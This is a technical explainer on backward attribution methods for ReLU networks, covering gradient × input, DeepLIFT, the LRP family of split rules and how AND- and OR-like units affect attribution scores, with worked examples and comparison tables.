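# Backward attribution through ReLU networks and the choice of split rule

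## What is passed backward through a ReLU network, and where must a rule choose?

Backward attribution explains one output of a neural network, such as the score an image classifier gives to "boat". The method assigns a quantity called relevance to that output and passes it back, layer by layer, to the inputs. The relevance that reaches each pixel, word or measurement is that input's attribution, which is how much of the output the method credits to it.

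Backward attribution is appealing partly because it is fast. The obvious alternative is to cover patches of the image one at a time and measure how the score changes, which takes a new run of the network for each patch. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, timed both on VGG-16, a standard image classifier, and got 2.4 explanations per second from covering patches and 204.1 from a method that needs a single backward pass. But a backward pass needs a rule for dividing each unit's relevance among its inputs, and the trained weights alone do not determine that rule.

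### A ReLU network is linear around almost every input

A ReLU network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes the numbers coming out of the layer below (the activations aⱼ), multiplies each by a weight wⱼₖ, adds up the products and adds a constant of its own, the bias bₖ. The result is the unit's pre-activation:

zₖ = Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ + bₖ

The unit then applies the rectified linear unit function, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), and passes the result to the next layer. If the pre-activation is positive, the unit is active and outputs that value unchanged. Otherwise the unit is inactive and outputs zero. Without a nonlinear function like this, extra layers would add nothing, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore calls the activation function the source of a network's expressive power.

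Once we know which units are active, each ReLU simply multiplies its input by 1 or 0, so the whole network becomes a single affine function, meaning a linear function plus a constant. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, call the list of on and off states an activation pattern. In their small example, a network with two inputs and six hidden units has seven patterns, each with its own region of the plane. Some regions share the same affine formula, so the network has only three different formulas.

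The formula changes only at the borders between regions. Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, proves that these borders fit inside a finite number of hyperplanes, so they have zero volume. So for almost every input x, the network is exactly f(x′) = J·x′ + c for all x′ close enough to x. Here J is the gradient, the list of derivatives of the output with respect to each input, and c is the combined contribution of the biases in that region.

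### The gradient as the default backward pass

A small network with two inputs and three hidden units will serve for the rest of the section:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1)
- h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1)
- h₃ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂)
- y = 2h₁ + h₂ + 5h₃ − 2

At the input x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1, the three pre-activations are 3, 4 and −1. The first two units are active and the third is inactive, so the output is 2·3 + 4 + 0 − 2 = 8.

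The chain rule already supplies a backward pass. It starts with a 1 at the output. Each hidden unit receives that 1 times its weight to the output, so h₁ gets 2, h₂ gets 1 and h₃ gets 5. An active ReLU passes its number on and an inactive one blocks it. Since h₃ is inactive, its 5 goes no further. The remaining numbers are multiplied by the next set of weights and added up at each input. The first input gets 1·2 + 2·1 = 4 and the second gets 2·2 − 1·1 = 3. These two sums are the gradient, which deep learning libraries compute this way during training.

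A gradient describes how the output would change, but does not explain why the output is as large as it is. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) illustrates this with a car detector. Sensitivity scores show what would make the image more or less of a car, when the user probably wanted to know what makes it a car.

Multiplying each derivative by the input's value, a method called gradient × input, comes closer to answering the second question. In the example, it gives 4·2 = 8 to x₁ and 3·1 = 3 to x₂. For a ReLU network with no biases, these products always add up to the output. Doubling the input of such a network doubles its output, and more generally f(tx) = t·f(x) for any positive t. Differentiating both sides with respect to t at t = 1 gives Σᵢ xᵢ·∂f/∂xᵢ = f(x).

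Because the example has biases, its scores add up to 11 when the output is 8. The biases account for the difference of −3. The output's own bias contributes −2, the bias of h₁ contributes 2·(−1) = −2, and the bias of h₂ contributes 1·1 = +1. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, proved that in a ReLU network, gradient × input plus each bias times the derivative of the output with respect to that bias always equals the output exactly.

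The bias part can be large. Srinivas and Fleuret count the constants from batch normalisation, which rescales activations using running averages, as biases, and they found that in practical networks these are often much larger than the explicit biases. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) adds that when few ReLUs are active in the deep layers, gradients shrink and the biases can supply a substantial part of the output.

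An extreme case is the one-input function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which Srinivas and Fleuret take from earlier work. At x = 2 the ReLU is off and the output is 1. The gradient is 0, so x gets no attribution and the leading constant 1 gets all of it. Yet changing x to 0 would change the output to 0. Whether a score of zero for x is a mistake depends on what the score is meant to measure, and much of the disagreement between rules comes from this question.

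### Shares and conservation

Gradient × input has a second description that makes it easier to compare with other rules. Give each unit a relevance Rₖ, starting with the output value itself at the top. Each unit hands a share of its relevance to each unit below, and a unit's relevance is the sum of what it receives from above:

Rⱼ = Σₖ sⱼₖRₖ

The number sⱼₖ is the share of unit k's relevance that goes to unit j, and a split rule sets these shares. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) observes that gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP, a family of rules based on each input's contribution) and the rules later adapted to transformers all follow a backward recursion of this general kind.

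A split rule recovers gradient × input if each input's share is its contribution divided by the pre-activation, sⱼₖ = aⱼwⱼₖ/zₖ, and the bias gets bₖ/zₖ. An active ReLU has aₖ = zₖ, so if Rₖ is the activation times the gradient at unit k, the zₖ in the denominator cancels and leaves aⱼ times the ordinary chain-rule gradient.

In the example, the output of 8 is the sum of 6 from h₁, 4 from h₂, 0 from h₃ and −2 from the bias, and each receives its contribution as relevance. At h₁, each input contributes 2 and the bias contributes −1, which gives a pre-activation of 3. The relevance of h₁ is 6, twice its pre-activation, so these contributions double to 4, 4 and −2. At h₂, the contributions are 4 from x₁, −1 from x₂ and 1 from the bias. They already sum to its relevance of 4, so they are passed back unchanged. The totals are 8 for x₁, 3 for x₂ and −3 for the biases, as before.

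Relevance has been conserved at every step, meaning that the relevance a unit passes down, including any share given to its bias, equals what it received. Montavon and colleagues compare this to electric current, where whatever flows into a junction must flow out. Some authors count only the relevance that reaches the inputs, and by this stricter standard a bias makes relevance appear or disappear. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) gives the inputs' total under proportional sharing as Rₖ(1 − bₖ/zₖ). For h₁ that is 6·(1 + 1/3) = 8, more than the 6 it received, because the inputs also offset a negative bias.

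Conservation is a weak requirement. Bach and colleagues, who introduced LRP, defined it as a set of constraints that many different algorithms can meet, and they gave an example of one that produces misleading scores. Suppose two inputs contribute 5 and −2 to an output of 3. Dividing the 3 in proportion to the contributions' absolute values gives scores of about 2.14 and 0.86. These add up to 3, but the second input gets a positive score even though it lowered the output.

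### Where a rule must choose

The most basic choice is how to divide relevance among summands. It is usually divided in proportion to their contributions, which seems almost the only option when all contributions are positive and there is no bias. Otherwise, the rule must also specify how to treat negative contributions and what share the bias gets. The same network at the same input shows how much the attributions depend on these choices.

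| Shares at every unit | x₁ | x₂ | Biases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional, bias included (gradient × input) | 8 | 3 | −3 | 8 |
| Proportional among inputs, bias left out | 6.67 | 1.33 | 0 | 8 |
| Positive contributions only, positive biases included | 4.96 | 2.40 | 0.64 | 8 |

All three rows conserve relevance. The score of x₁ is five times that of x₂ in the second row, but only about twice in the third. Most of this difference arises at h₂, where x₂ contributes −1. A rule that ignores negative contributions gives x₂ a score of zero there, while the second row gives it a score slightly below −1, because leaving out the bias means the remaining contributions must be scaled up to account for all of h₂'s relevance.

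*Robust Explainability* (2021) describes methods in which a ReLU also blocks any negative signal arriving from the layer above, which can make an image's attribution map look cleaner. These methods alter the gradient, so the exact accounting with the biases no longer applies to them in general.

Both the gradient and proportional sharing pass nothing down through an inactive unit, such as h₃ in the example. But a unit can be inactive because its inputs cancel. The function 1 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁) returns 1 when two binary inputs agree and 0 when they differ (the logical operation XNOR). At (1, 1), the inputs cancel inside both hidden units, so both units output zero and all of the relevance goes to the constant. *CAFE* (2023), a paper on conflicts between input features, uses XNOR at this input as its example of a conflict that existing methods often fail to reveal. A rule could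 try to pass relevance through an inactive unit, but it would first need a justification for assigning any relevance to a unit whose output is zero.

Many image networks also contain units that output the maximum of their inputs, usually a small patch of the layer below. The gradient sends everything to the largest input. Bach and colleagues reach the same answer by treating the maximum as the limit of a series of averages that weight large values more and more heavily.

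A maximum can also be written with a ReLU, as max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b). Armenta notes that the two forms are interchangeable for gradient × input, but they are not interchangeable for every rule. Suppose a = 3 and b = 2. In the rewritten form, b contributes 2 directly and the ReLU contributes 1. Proportional sharing splits that 1 into 3 for a and −2 for b, so the final scores are 3 and 0, the same as giving the whole output to the larger input. If only positive contributions count, the ReLU's 1 goes entirely to a, and the final scores are 1 for a and 2 for b, so the smaller input gets the larger score even though the function is the same.

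### The reference input

A score for how much x₁ contributed implies a comparison with a situation in which x₁ did not contribute. A neutral reference input x′, or baseline, makes that comparison explicit. The quantity to divide is then f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the outputs at the actual input and at the reference. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the common choices of baseline, including an all-zero input, the average of the data, a random training example and, for images, a blurred copy.

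Gradient × input uses zero as its reference only when the network has no biases, even though the multiplier xᵢ is the distance from zero. The example network outputs 8 at x and −1 at (0, 0), so the difference to explain would be 9, but gradient × input gives the two inputs a total of 11. The gradient at x contains no information about the regions between x and the reference. Rules such as DeepLIFT use the reference at each step by comparing every unit's activation with its value at the reference.

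The choice of reference can matter as much as the choice of rule. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), using integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a straight line from the reference to the input. With (0, 0) as the reference, each input gets ½. With (1, 0), the first input gets 0 and the second gets 1. Both results are correct for their reference, so a score is incomplete without it.

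### Credit and the effect of an intervention

People first wanted attributions to check models. Samek and colleagues give the example of a medical classifier that has learned to rely on an artefact of image quality. A map of the relevant pixels could expose this before the system reaches patients. Engineers now also act on attributions. *Playing the Network Backward* lists work that uses them to correct spurious behaviour in vision models, to find the attention heads that retrieve information in language models, and to steer the text a model produces. Errors in the attributions then carry over into these procedures.

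An input's score need not equal the drop in output when that input is removed, although these uses can suggest that it does. In the example network, gradient × input gave 8 to x₁ and 3 to x₂, but setting either input to zero lowers the output by 3, from 8 to 5. The drop matches the score for x₂. It is smaller than the score for x₁ because setting x₁ to zero switches on h₃, which x₁ had kept off, and h₃ adds 5 to the output.

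The scores were correct for one linear region, but removing x₁ moved the input outside it. The survey *Toward Transparent AI* (2022) states that gradient-based explanations are only as valid as the local linear approximation behind them and cannot directly provide causal explanations. Conservation does not remove this limitation, because it guarantees only that the scores add up to the correct total.

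Averaging over a wider range of inputs does not remove the problem either. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) covers methods that treat non-interacting features separately and whose scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and on a reference. These include integrated gradients and SHAP, which averages each feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. The theorems show that, for moderately rich classes of models and without strong extra assumptions about the training or the data, using these scores to predict the model's behavior on a changed input is not guaranteed to work better than random guessing. The scores may still be useful for predicting a particular network's behavior, but checking this requires changing the input and running the network again.

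## Which ReLU units behave like AND and which like OR, and what does the gradient see?

An input's score can differ from the effect of removing it, and the difference depends largely on how the unit combines its inputs. Some units act like a logical AND and respond only when several inputs are present together, while others act like OR and respond fully when any one of several is present. Two inputs, each 0 (off) or 1 (on), are enough to show both behaviors.

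### Building AND and OR from ReLUs

A single ReLU computes AND:

AND = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

With one input on, the sum is 1 and the bias cancels it. With both on, the unit outputs 1.

The bias sets how many inputs must be on for the unit to output more than zero. Suppose a unit has n inputs, each with weight 1, and a bias of −(k − 1). It outputs zero when fewer than k inputs are on, 1 when k are on, and 1 more for each further input. For example, with five inputs and a bias of −2, the unit outputs 1, 2 or 3 when three, four or five inputs are on. Setting k = n gives an AND of any number of inputs, which is the form *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) uses.

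Setting k = 1 removes the bias and leaves ReLU(x₁ + x₂). This unit responds to either input, but it outputs 2 when both are on, so it adds its inputs rather than computing a true OR. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (Ghoukasian and Kratsios, 2026) proves that no other weights or bias can fix this. The output must be 0 when both inputs are off, so the bias b cannot be positive. Each input alone must produce 1, so each weight must be 1 − b. With both inputs on, the pre-activation is 2(1 − b) + b = 2 − b, which is at least 2.

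OR therefore needs some further step after the ReLU. Two circuits supply it in different ways:

- Circuit A: 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)
- Circuit B: ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The hidden unit in circuit A is active only when both inputs are off, and the output is on only when that unit is inactive. Circuit B adds the inputs and subtracts whatever exceeds 1.

The two circuits agree whenever the inputs, and therefore their sum s = x₁ + x₂, are non-negative. If s is between 0 and 1, circuit A gives 1 − (1 − s) = s and circuit B gives s − 0 = s. If s is 1 or more, circuit A gives 1 − 0 = 1 and circuit B gives s − (s − 1) = 1. Both therefore compute the smaller of s and 1. They differ only when s is negative, where A outputs s and B outputs 0. ReLU outputs are never negative, so replacing one circuit with the other above a network's first layer would not change what the network computes.

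### The gradient at a satisfied AND and a satisfied OR

With both inputs on, all three circuits output 1. The table compares gradient × input with two experiments: switching one input off when both are on, and switching one input on when both are off.

| Circuit | Gradient × input, each input | Biases | Fall in output when one input is removed | Rise in output when one input is added to (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
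| AND | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| OR, circuit A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| OR, circuit B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Gradient × input matches the removal column exactly and does not reflect the addition column. Removing an input takes s from 2 to 1, and all three circuits are linear over that range. Adding an input when none are present takes s from 0 to 1, which is a different linear region. There AND is flat and OR rises, the reverse of their behavior between 1 and 2.

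When a two-input AND is satisfied, the gradient assigns the full output of 1 to each input, for a total of 2. In this region the unit computes x₁ + x₂ − 1, so the bias receives −1, which brings the total back to 1. That −1 is also what the formula would give at (0, 0), where the unit actually outputs 0. The mismatch grows with the number of inputs. For an AND of ten inputs, the inputs receive 10 in total and the bias receives −9, although the output is still 1.

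For a satisfied OR, the gradient is zero in both circuits. In circuit A, the hidden unit is off, so no gradient passes through it. In circuit B, both hidden units are on. The first contributes 1 to each input's gradient and the second contributes −1, so they cancel. Rules that ignore negative contributions miss this cancellation and can score A and B differently.

In both experiments, the individual effects fail to add up to the total change in output. Going from (0, 0) to (1, 1) raises the output by 1 in every case, but the two removal effects add up to 2 for AND and 0 for OR, and the two addition effects add up to 0 for AND and 2 for OR. Someone who only removed inputs one at a time would conclude that neither input of the OR mattered, and someone who only added them one at a time to (0, 0) would conclude the same about the AND.

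Inputs of exactly 0 and 1 also cause a technical problem. When only x₁ is on, s is 1, which is on the border between two linear regions, where a ReLU has no unique slope. Deep learning libraries usually set that slope to 0. Gradient × input then gives x₁ a score of 0 in circuit A and 1 in circuit B, although removing x₁ lowers the output from 1 to 0 in both circuits.

### Saturation and thresholds

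The OR and AND cases are instances of two general failures of the gradient, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) described in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* to motivate DeepLIFT.

They call the first failure saturation. Once the output has reached its limit, small changes to the inputs have no effect and the gradient is zero. Their example has the form of circuit A with both inputs on, where removing inputs one at a time does not reveal the problem either. Other activation functions saturate too. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) give the example of sigmoid and tanh gates in recurrent networks, whose gradients are close to zero at high and low inputs even when those inputs matter a great deal. Their paper, *Not Just A Black Box*, is an earlier account of DeepLIFT.

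Deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation, two methods for visualising image classifiers, fail on circuit A even before it saturates. Both discard negative signals at each ReLU during the backward pass. The signal from the output of circuit A to its hidden unit is −1, so both methods discard it and give both inputs zero. They do this even at x₁ = 0.3 and x₂ = 0.4, where the output is 0.7 and gradient × input correctly credits the inputs with 0.3 and 0.4.

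The second failure occurs at a threshold. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje consider a single unit with a bias of −10, ReLU(x − 10). At x = 9.99 the unit outputs 0, and gradient × input assigns 0 to both x and the bias. At x = 10.01 the output rises only to 0.01, but gradient × input assigns −10 to the bias and 10.01 to x, about a thousand times the output.

The double counting of AND comes from the same jump. At x₁ = x₂ = 0.49 the AND unit is off and both scores are zero. At x₁ = x₂ = 0.51 it outputs 0.02, and each input gets a score of 0.51. An attribution map can therefore show two strong features behind a barely active unit, because the map omits the bias and the large negative score that balances them.

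DeepLIFT's Rescale rule avoids both problems by distributing the change from the reference. With a reference of zero, it assigns 0.01 to x and nothing to the bias in the threshold example. In circuit A, it lets relevance through the inactive hidden unit because the unit's activation changed from 1 at the reference to 0.

### Boolean computation in trained networks

These circuits are hand-made, and a network trained by gradient descent need not contain anything like them. The clearest evidence that some do comes from small networks trained on logical formulas. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained a network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden units and one output on formulas that are true when both inputs are on in at least one of eight specified pairs. The hidden units with positive weights to the output had nearly equal weights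 for the two inputs in each pair and a clearly negative bias. Each unit therefore acted like the AND unit with a learned threshold, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − b), but for several pairs at once. One unit responded to four pairs, and the pair x₃ and x₁₁ was spread over six units.

A unit shared in this way also responds to wrong combinations, such as one input from each of two pairs. The network compensated with hidden units that had negative weights to the output. These units tended to give the two members of a pair weights of opposite sign, so they became active and lowered the output when one member was present without the other. When both members are on, the two weights largely offset each other. The gradient assigns nothing to a unit that is off for this reason, although the unit helps make the network require both inputs. In a related network trained on groups of four inputs, the AND-like patterns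 had settled while the error was still around 55 percent, and the error disappeared only after the units that lower the output had formed.

OR looked different depending on the rest of the task. Adler and colleagues trained the same kind of network on a plain OR of all 16 inputs and compared the biases of hidden units with positive output weights. Over ten trainings, these biases averaged −0.61 for the paired-AND task and 0.0079 for OR. A unit with almost no bias is close to the plain sum ReLU(x₁ + x₂), so its gradient does not vanish when several inputs are on. Any flattening in the OR network occurs at the final sigmoid, which turns the score into a probability.

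They then tried an AND of eight ORs, expecting the hidden layer to compute the ORs, but the network learned something close to circuit A. Most hidden units approximated ReLU(b − x₁ − x₂), which is active when both inputs of an OR are off, and had negative output weights, so a failed OR lowered the output. To the extent that the units follow this form, an input that satisfies an OR switches off the units for that OR, and the gradient through them is zero. The match was imperfect because the biases were usually smaller than the formula requires, and a few were negative.

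The same group also trained a network to find four consecutive ones in a 128-bit string, a task one step closer to vision. The network classified 99 percent of test strings correctly. An average of 12.77 hidden units had positive weights on any given run of four positions, and all of these units had negative biases, as AND requires. A simple decoder using only these units decided whether a run was present with error rates of about 7 to 8 percent, compared with 1 to 2 percent for the full network. So the AND-like units do most of the computation here, but the other units noticeably reduce the error.

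### An AND without an AND unit

A network can also compute AND accurately even if no single unit does. Newgas (2025) trained a network in *Compressed Computation* to compute the AND of every pair among 100 inputs, with three inputs on at a time. In the main experiments, the network had 1,000 hidden units for the 4,950 pairs, followed by a linear layer that read off the answers. Each unit's weights settled near two values, one positive and one negative, such as 0.1 and −0.25. Every unit contributed to every output, even when there were enough units to give each pair its own.

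For any two inputs, the hidden units fall into four classes according to the signs of their two weights. Newgas works through a simplified version that ignores the other inputs and gives each unit a bias of 0.05:

| Inputs on | Both weights positive | Only the first positive | Only the second positive | Both negative | AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
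| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is four times the sum of the two same-sign classes minus the two mixed classes. It is exactly AND, so the effects of removal and addition are still 1 and 0, but gradient × input gives different scores. With both inputs on, only the first class is active, and it contributes 4·(0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.05). Each input therefore gets 0.4 and the bias gets 0.2, whereas the single AND unit gave 1, 1 and −1. The scores no longer match the effect of removal because removing the first input switches on the units with a positive weight only for the second. These units were off when the gradient was taken, so they did not contribute to it, but once on they lower the output by a further 0.6.

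So the score of 1 for each input is specific to one way of building AND, and other networks with the same truth table can give other scores. Newgas's account of the circuit relies on approximations, and the clean two-valued weights may occur only in the toy problem. The solution also depends on sparse inputs. When ten or more inputs were on at once, some of the trained networks returned roughly 0.4 times the sum of the two inputs instead of their AND.

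The gradient can also fail to show a joint requirement in the task. In 2016 experiments, Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to recognise DNA sequences that contain two patterns together, GATA and CAGATG. A single AND unit with equal weights would give both patterns the same gradient × input score. In the sequence they plotted, gradient × input missed GATA, while DeepLIFT gave both patterns large scores. One sequence is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it rules out treating the whole network as a single AND unit with equal weights.

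### How far the evidence reaches

Reading an AND from a larger network's hidden activations with a linear probe, a simple readout fitted to those activations, is little evidence that the network computes the AND. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how networks store and compute more features than they have units, describes a result by Hänni and colleagues that every pairwise AND can be read out approximately from suitable random layers. Newgas found much the same when he froze the first layer at random values. An AND that a probe can read may therefore play no part in the network's later computation.

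Networks also share units in non-Boolean tasks. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained 50 hidden ReLUs to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs that were rarely active together. The network used a different small set of units for each input. According to Shi and colleagues, each unit helped compute 10 to 12 inputs, and this happened only when the training objective penalized large errors more heavily than the usual squared error does. Under squared error, the network computed the ReLU of only half the inputs.

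For image classifiers, the evidence is more indirect. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) searches for the logical formula over visual concepts, such as water, that best matches the image regions where a unit is active. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) replaces this approximate search with one guaranteed to find the best match, and gives "((Cat OR Car) AND White)" as an example of the kind of formula it looks for. But people supply the concept labels, which need not correspond to anything the unit receives from the layer below. The 2020 method also converts each activation to on or off before matching. A formula can therefore fit a unit well without showing how strongly each input drives it, which is the information a split rule uses. For language models, *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) sorts connections into AND gates,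 OR gates and gates that simply add.

### Graded and mixed units

Whether a ReLU unit behaves like AND depends on the size of its inputs, which are rarely just 0 or 1 inside a network. The unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) turns on only when both inputs are active, provided neither exceeds 1. If active inputs have the value 2, either one alone turns the unit on, and both together give 3. The unit then behaves like OR, even though its weights and bias have not changed. Ghoukasian and Kratsios accordingly guarantee the logical meaning of their networks only for inputs of exactly 0 and 1.

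The same circuit can also behave like an AND for some input values and like an OR for others, so any single label would be wrong for some of them. One example is ReLU(s − 1) − ReLU(s − 2), where s is now the sum of all three inputs, which outputs 1 when at least two of them are on. With exactly two on, removing either one takes the output from 1 to 0, as in an AND. With all three on, removing any one leaves the output at 1, as in an OR, and the gradient is zero.

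Adler and colleagues found trained units that combine AND and OR logic. One pattern in their four-input task had weights of roughly −1, −1, −1 and 2 and a bias of 1. When the input with the positive weight is on, the unit acts like an OR on the absence of the other three. It is active if any of them is off, more strongly the more are off, and inactive if all are on. When the positively weighted input is off, the unit acts like an AND, because it is active only if the other three are off too. Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, also found AND-like units in small networks trained on four-input groups. In networks retrained after most of their weights were removed, they also found groups with two positive and two negative weights, and others with three positive and one negative, which match neither gate.

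## How do proportional rules divide relevance among a unit's inputs?

A proportional rule applies the same formula at every unit, whether the unit behaves like AND, OR or neither. The formula depends on the relevance Rₖ that arrived from above and the unit's contributions, which are the products aⱼwⱼₖ and the bias bₖ. The rules in the LRP family are of this kind and differ mainly in how they treat negative contributions and the bias.

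The positive part of a number u is u⁺ = max(u, 0), and the size of its negative part is u⁻ = max(−u, 0). For u = −3, u⁺ is 0 and u⁻ is 3.

### LRP-0 and the gradient

The basic rule, LRP-0, is the proportional sharing of the first section, with the pre-activation zₖ in the denominator:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / zₖ)·Rₖ

Negative contributions get negative shares, and the bias keeps the share bₖ/zₖ.

On a ReLU network this is gradient × input, as the first section showed. The match is easiest to see if each unit's relevance is written as its activation times a factor, Rₖ = aₖcₖ. The rule then becomes

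cⱼ = Σₖ wⱼₖ·(aₖ/zₖ)·cₖ

The ratio aₖ/zₖ is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one, so this is the chain rule. It starts from a factor of 1 at the output, so c is the gradient at every unit. Shrikumar and colleagues noted this equivalence in 2016. Samek and colleagues prove it for networks without biases, but the argument also works with biases if zₖ includes them.

Each of the other rules is a modified chain rule, with something other than the plain weight and the on/off switch in the middle.

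### The ε rule

LRP-0 divides by zₖ, which can be tiny when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. The ε rule adds a small constant to the denominator, with the same sign as zₖ:

Rⱼ = Σₖ aⱼwⱼₖ / (zₖ + ε·sign(zₖ)) · Rₖ

Negative contributions and the bias keep their signs, but the constant ε shrinks all shares and absorbs the difference. In a ReLU network, the rule multiplies the gradient signal at each active unit by aₖ/(aₖ + ε). With ε = 1, a unit with activation 10 passes on 91 percent of the signal, and a unit with activation 0.01 passes on about 1 percent.

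The ε rule reduces the threshold problem. At x = 10.01, gradient × input gave x a score of 10.01 for the unit ReLU(x − 10), which outputs only 0.01. With ε = 1, the ε rule lowers that score to about 0.1, which is still ten times the output.

How much relevance the rule removes therefore depends on the size of ε. The Julia-XAI software library's documentation, *LRP Rule Overview*, gives a default of one millionth, which does little more than prevent division by zero. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of classifiers for tissue images, used ε = 1 in the fully connected layer. At that value, the rule removes much of the relevance of weakly active units.

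### Rules that favour positive contributions

The γ rule increases every positive weight by a factor of 1 + γ before dividing:

Rⱼ = Σₖ aⱼ(wⱼₖ + γwⱼₖ⁺) / (Σⱼ aⱼ(wⱼₖ + γwⱼₖ⁺) + bₖ + γbₖ⁺) · Rₖ

The γ rule treats the bias like any other contribution, so it increases a positive bias and leaves a negative one unchanged. When γ is 0, the rule is LRP-0. Negative contributions still get negative shares, but these shrink toward zero as γ grows. A positive γ also limits the shares, which LRP-0 does not. With Julia-XAI's default of 0.25, the positive shares of an active unit can never add up to more than 5, or the negative ones to less than −4, however closely the contributions cancel. Samek and colleagues recommend the γ rule for the lower convolutional layers, where they consider it particularly robust.

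The z+ rule is the limit of very large γ. It drops negative contributions altogether:

Rⱼ = Σₖ aⱼwⱼₖ⁺ / (Σⱼ aⱼwⱼₖ⁺ + bₖ⁺) · Rₖ

A negative bias receives no relevance, but versions of the rule differ on positive biases. The 2017 tutorial by Montavon and colleagues leaves the bias out of the formula, so the inputs share all the relevance. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) treats a positive bias as one more neuron that can receive relevance, and the formula above does the same.

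Under the z+ rule, shares are never negative and always add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities. Consider a random path that starts at the output and moves down one layer at a time, reaching each unit below with a probability equal to its share. An input's attribution is the output times the probability that the path ends at that input. In the example network of the first section, the path ends at x₁ with probability 0.62, at x₂ with probability 0.30 and at a bias with probability 0.08. Multiplying these by the output of 8 gives the scores in that section, 4.96, 2.40 and 0.64.

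Excitation Backprop, which Zhang and colleagues developed separately from LRP, uses this random path. *Playing the Network Backward* describes it as an absorbing Markov chain, a random process that moves between states until it reaches one it cannot leave, and notes that the method is the same rule as z+.

The αβ rule keeps negative contributions but divides them separately. Let Pₖ be the sum of a unit's positive contributions and Nₖ the total size of its negative ones, both including the bias where it has the right sign. Then

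Rⱼ = Σₖ (α·(aⱼwⱼₖ)⁺/Pₖ − β·(aⱼwⱼₖ)⁻/Nₖ)·Rₖ, with α − β = 1

With α = 1 and β = 0, this is the z+ rule. The other common choice is α = 2 and β = 1, written (2, 1). The tutorial describes the second term as "counter-relevance", which the rule assigns to inputs in proportion to how strongly they inhibit the unit.

The constants α and β fix how much relevance goes to the positive and negative contributions, regardless of their relative sizes. If a unit has contributions of 10 and −0.01, LRP-0 gives the second input a share of about −0.001, while (2, 1) gives it −1. If a unit has no negative contributions, the second term is empty and the unit passes down α times the relevance it received. The condition α − β = 1 therefore guarantees conservation only where both kinds of contribution are present. For the plain sum ReLU(x₁ + x₂) with both inputs on, the output is 2, but (2, 1) as written gives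 each input 2, for a total of 4.

The unit h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 1) from the first section has contributions of 4, −1 and 1 at the input (2, 1). Its relevance of 4 splits as follows.

| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | Bias | Absorbed by ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 4 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| ε = 1 | 3.2 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| γ = 0.25 | 3.81 | −0.76 | 0.95 | 0 |
| αβ with (2, 1) | 6.4 | −4 | 1.6 | 0 |
| z+ | 3.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

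The score of x₂ runs from 0 to −4, although all five rules start from the same contributions.

Users have mostly chosen α and β by trial and error. According to the tutorial, (2, 1) worked well on CaffeNet, an early image classifier, while (1, 0) was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. In the 2015 paper, (2, 1) tended to produce overly sparse heatmaps on GoogleNet and a lot of negative relevance on handwritten digits. Many users also mix rules within one network. Julia-XAI lists LRP-0 for the upper layers, ε for the middle ones and γ, αβ or z+ for the lower ones, and the study of tissue images used ε in the fully connected layer and αβ in the convolutional layers.

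### Rules for the input layer

Hidden activations in a ReLU network are never negative, so each contribution has the same sign as its weight. Input pixels, however, can be negative after preprocessing, and a value of zero may mean black or grey. The rules above would give a pixel with value zero no relevance, even if the network depended on its being black.

For inputs that can take any real value, the w² rule uses only the weights:

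Rᵢ = Σₖ wᵢₖ² / Σᵢ wᵢₖ² · Rₖ

Under the w² rule, all shares are positive and the bias gets none. An input's value doesn't affect its share, though it does affect which units are active and how much relevance they hold. The rule can therefore violate a condition that Bach and colleagues suggested for LRP, which is that the larger of two positive contributions should never get the smaller share. For example, if inputs of 10 and 1 have weights of 1 and 2, they contribute 10 and 2, but the rule gives them 20 and 80 percent of the relevance.

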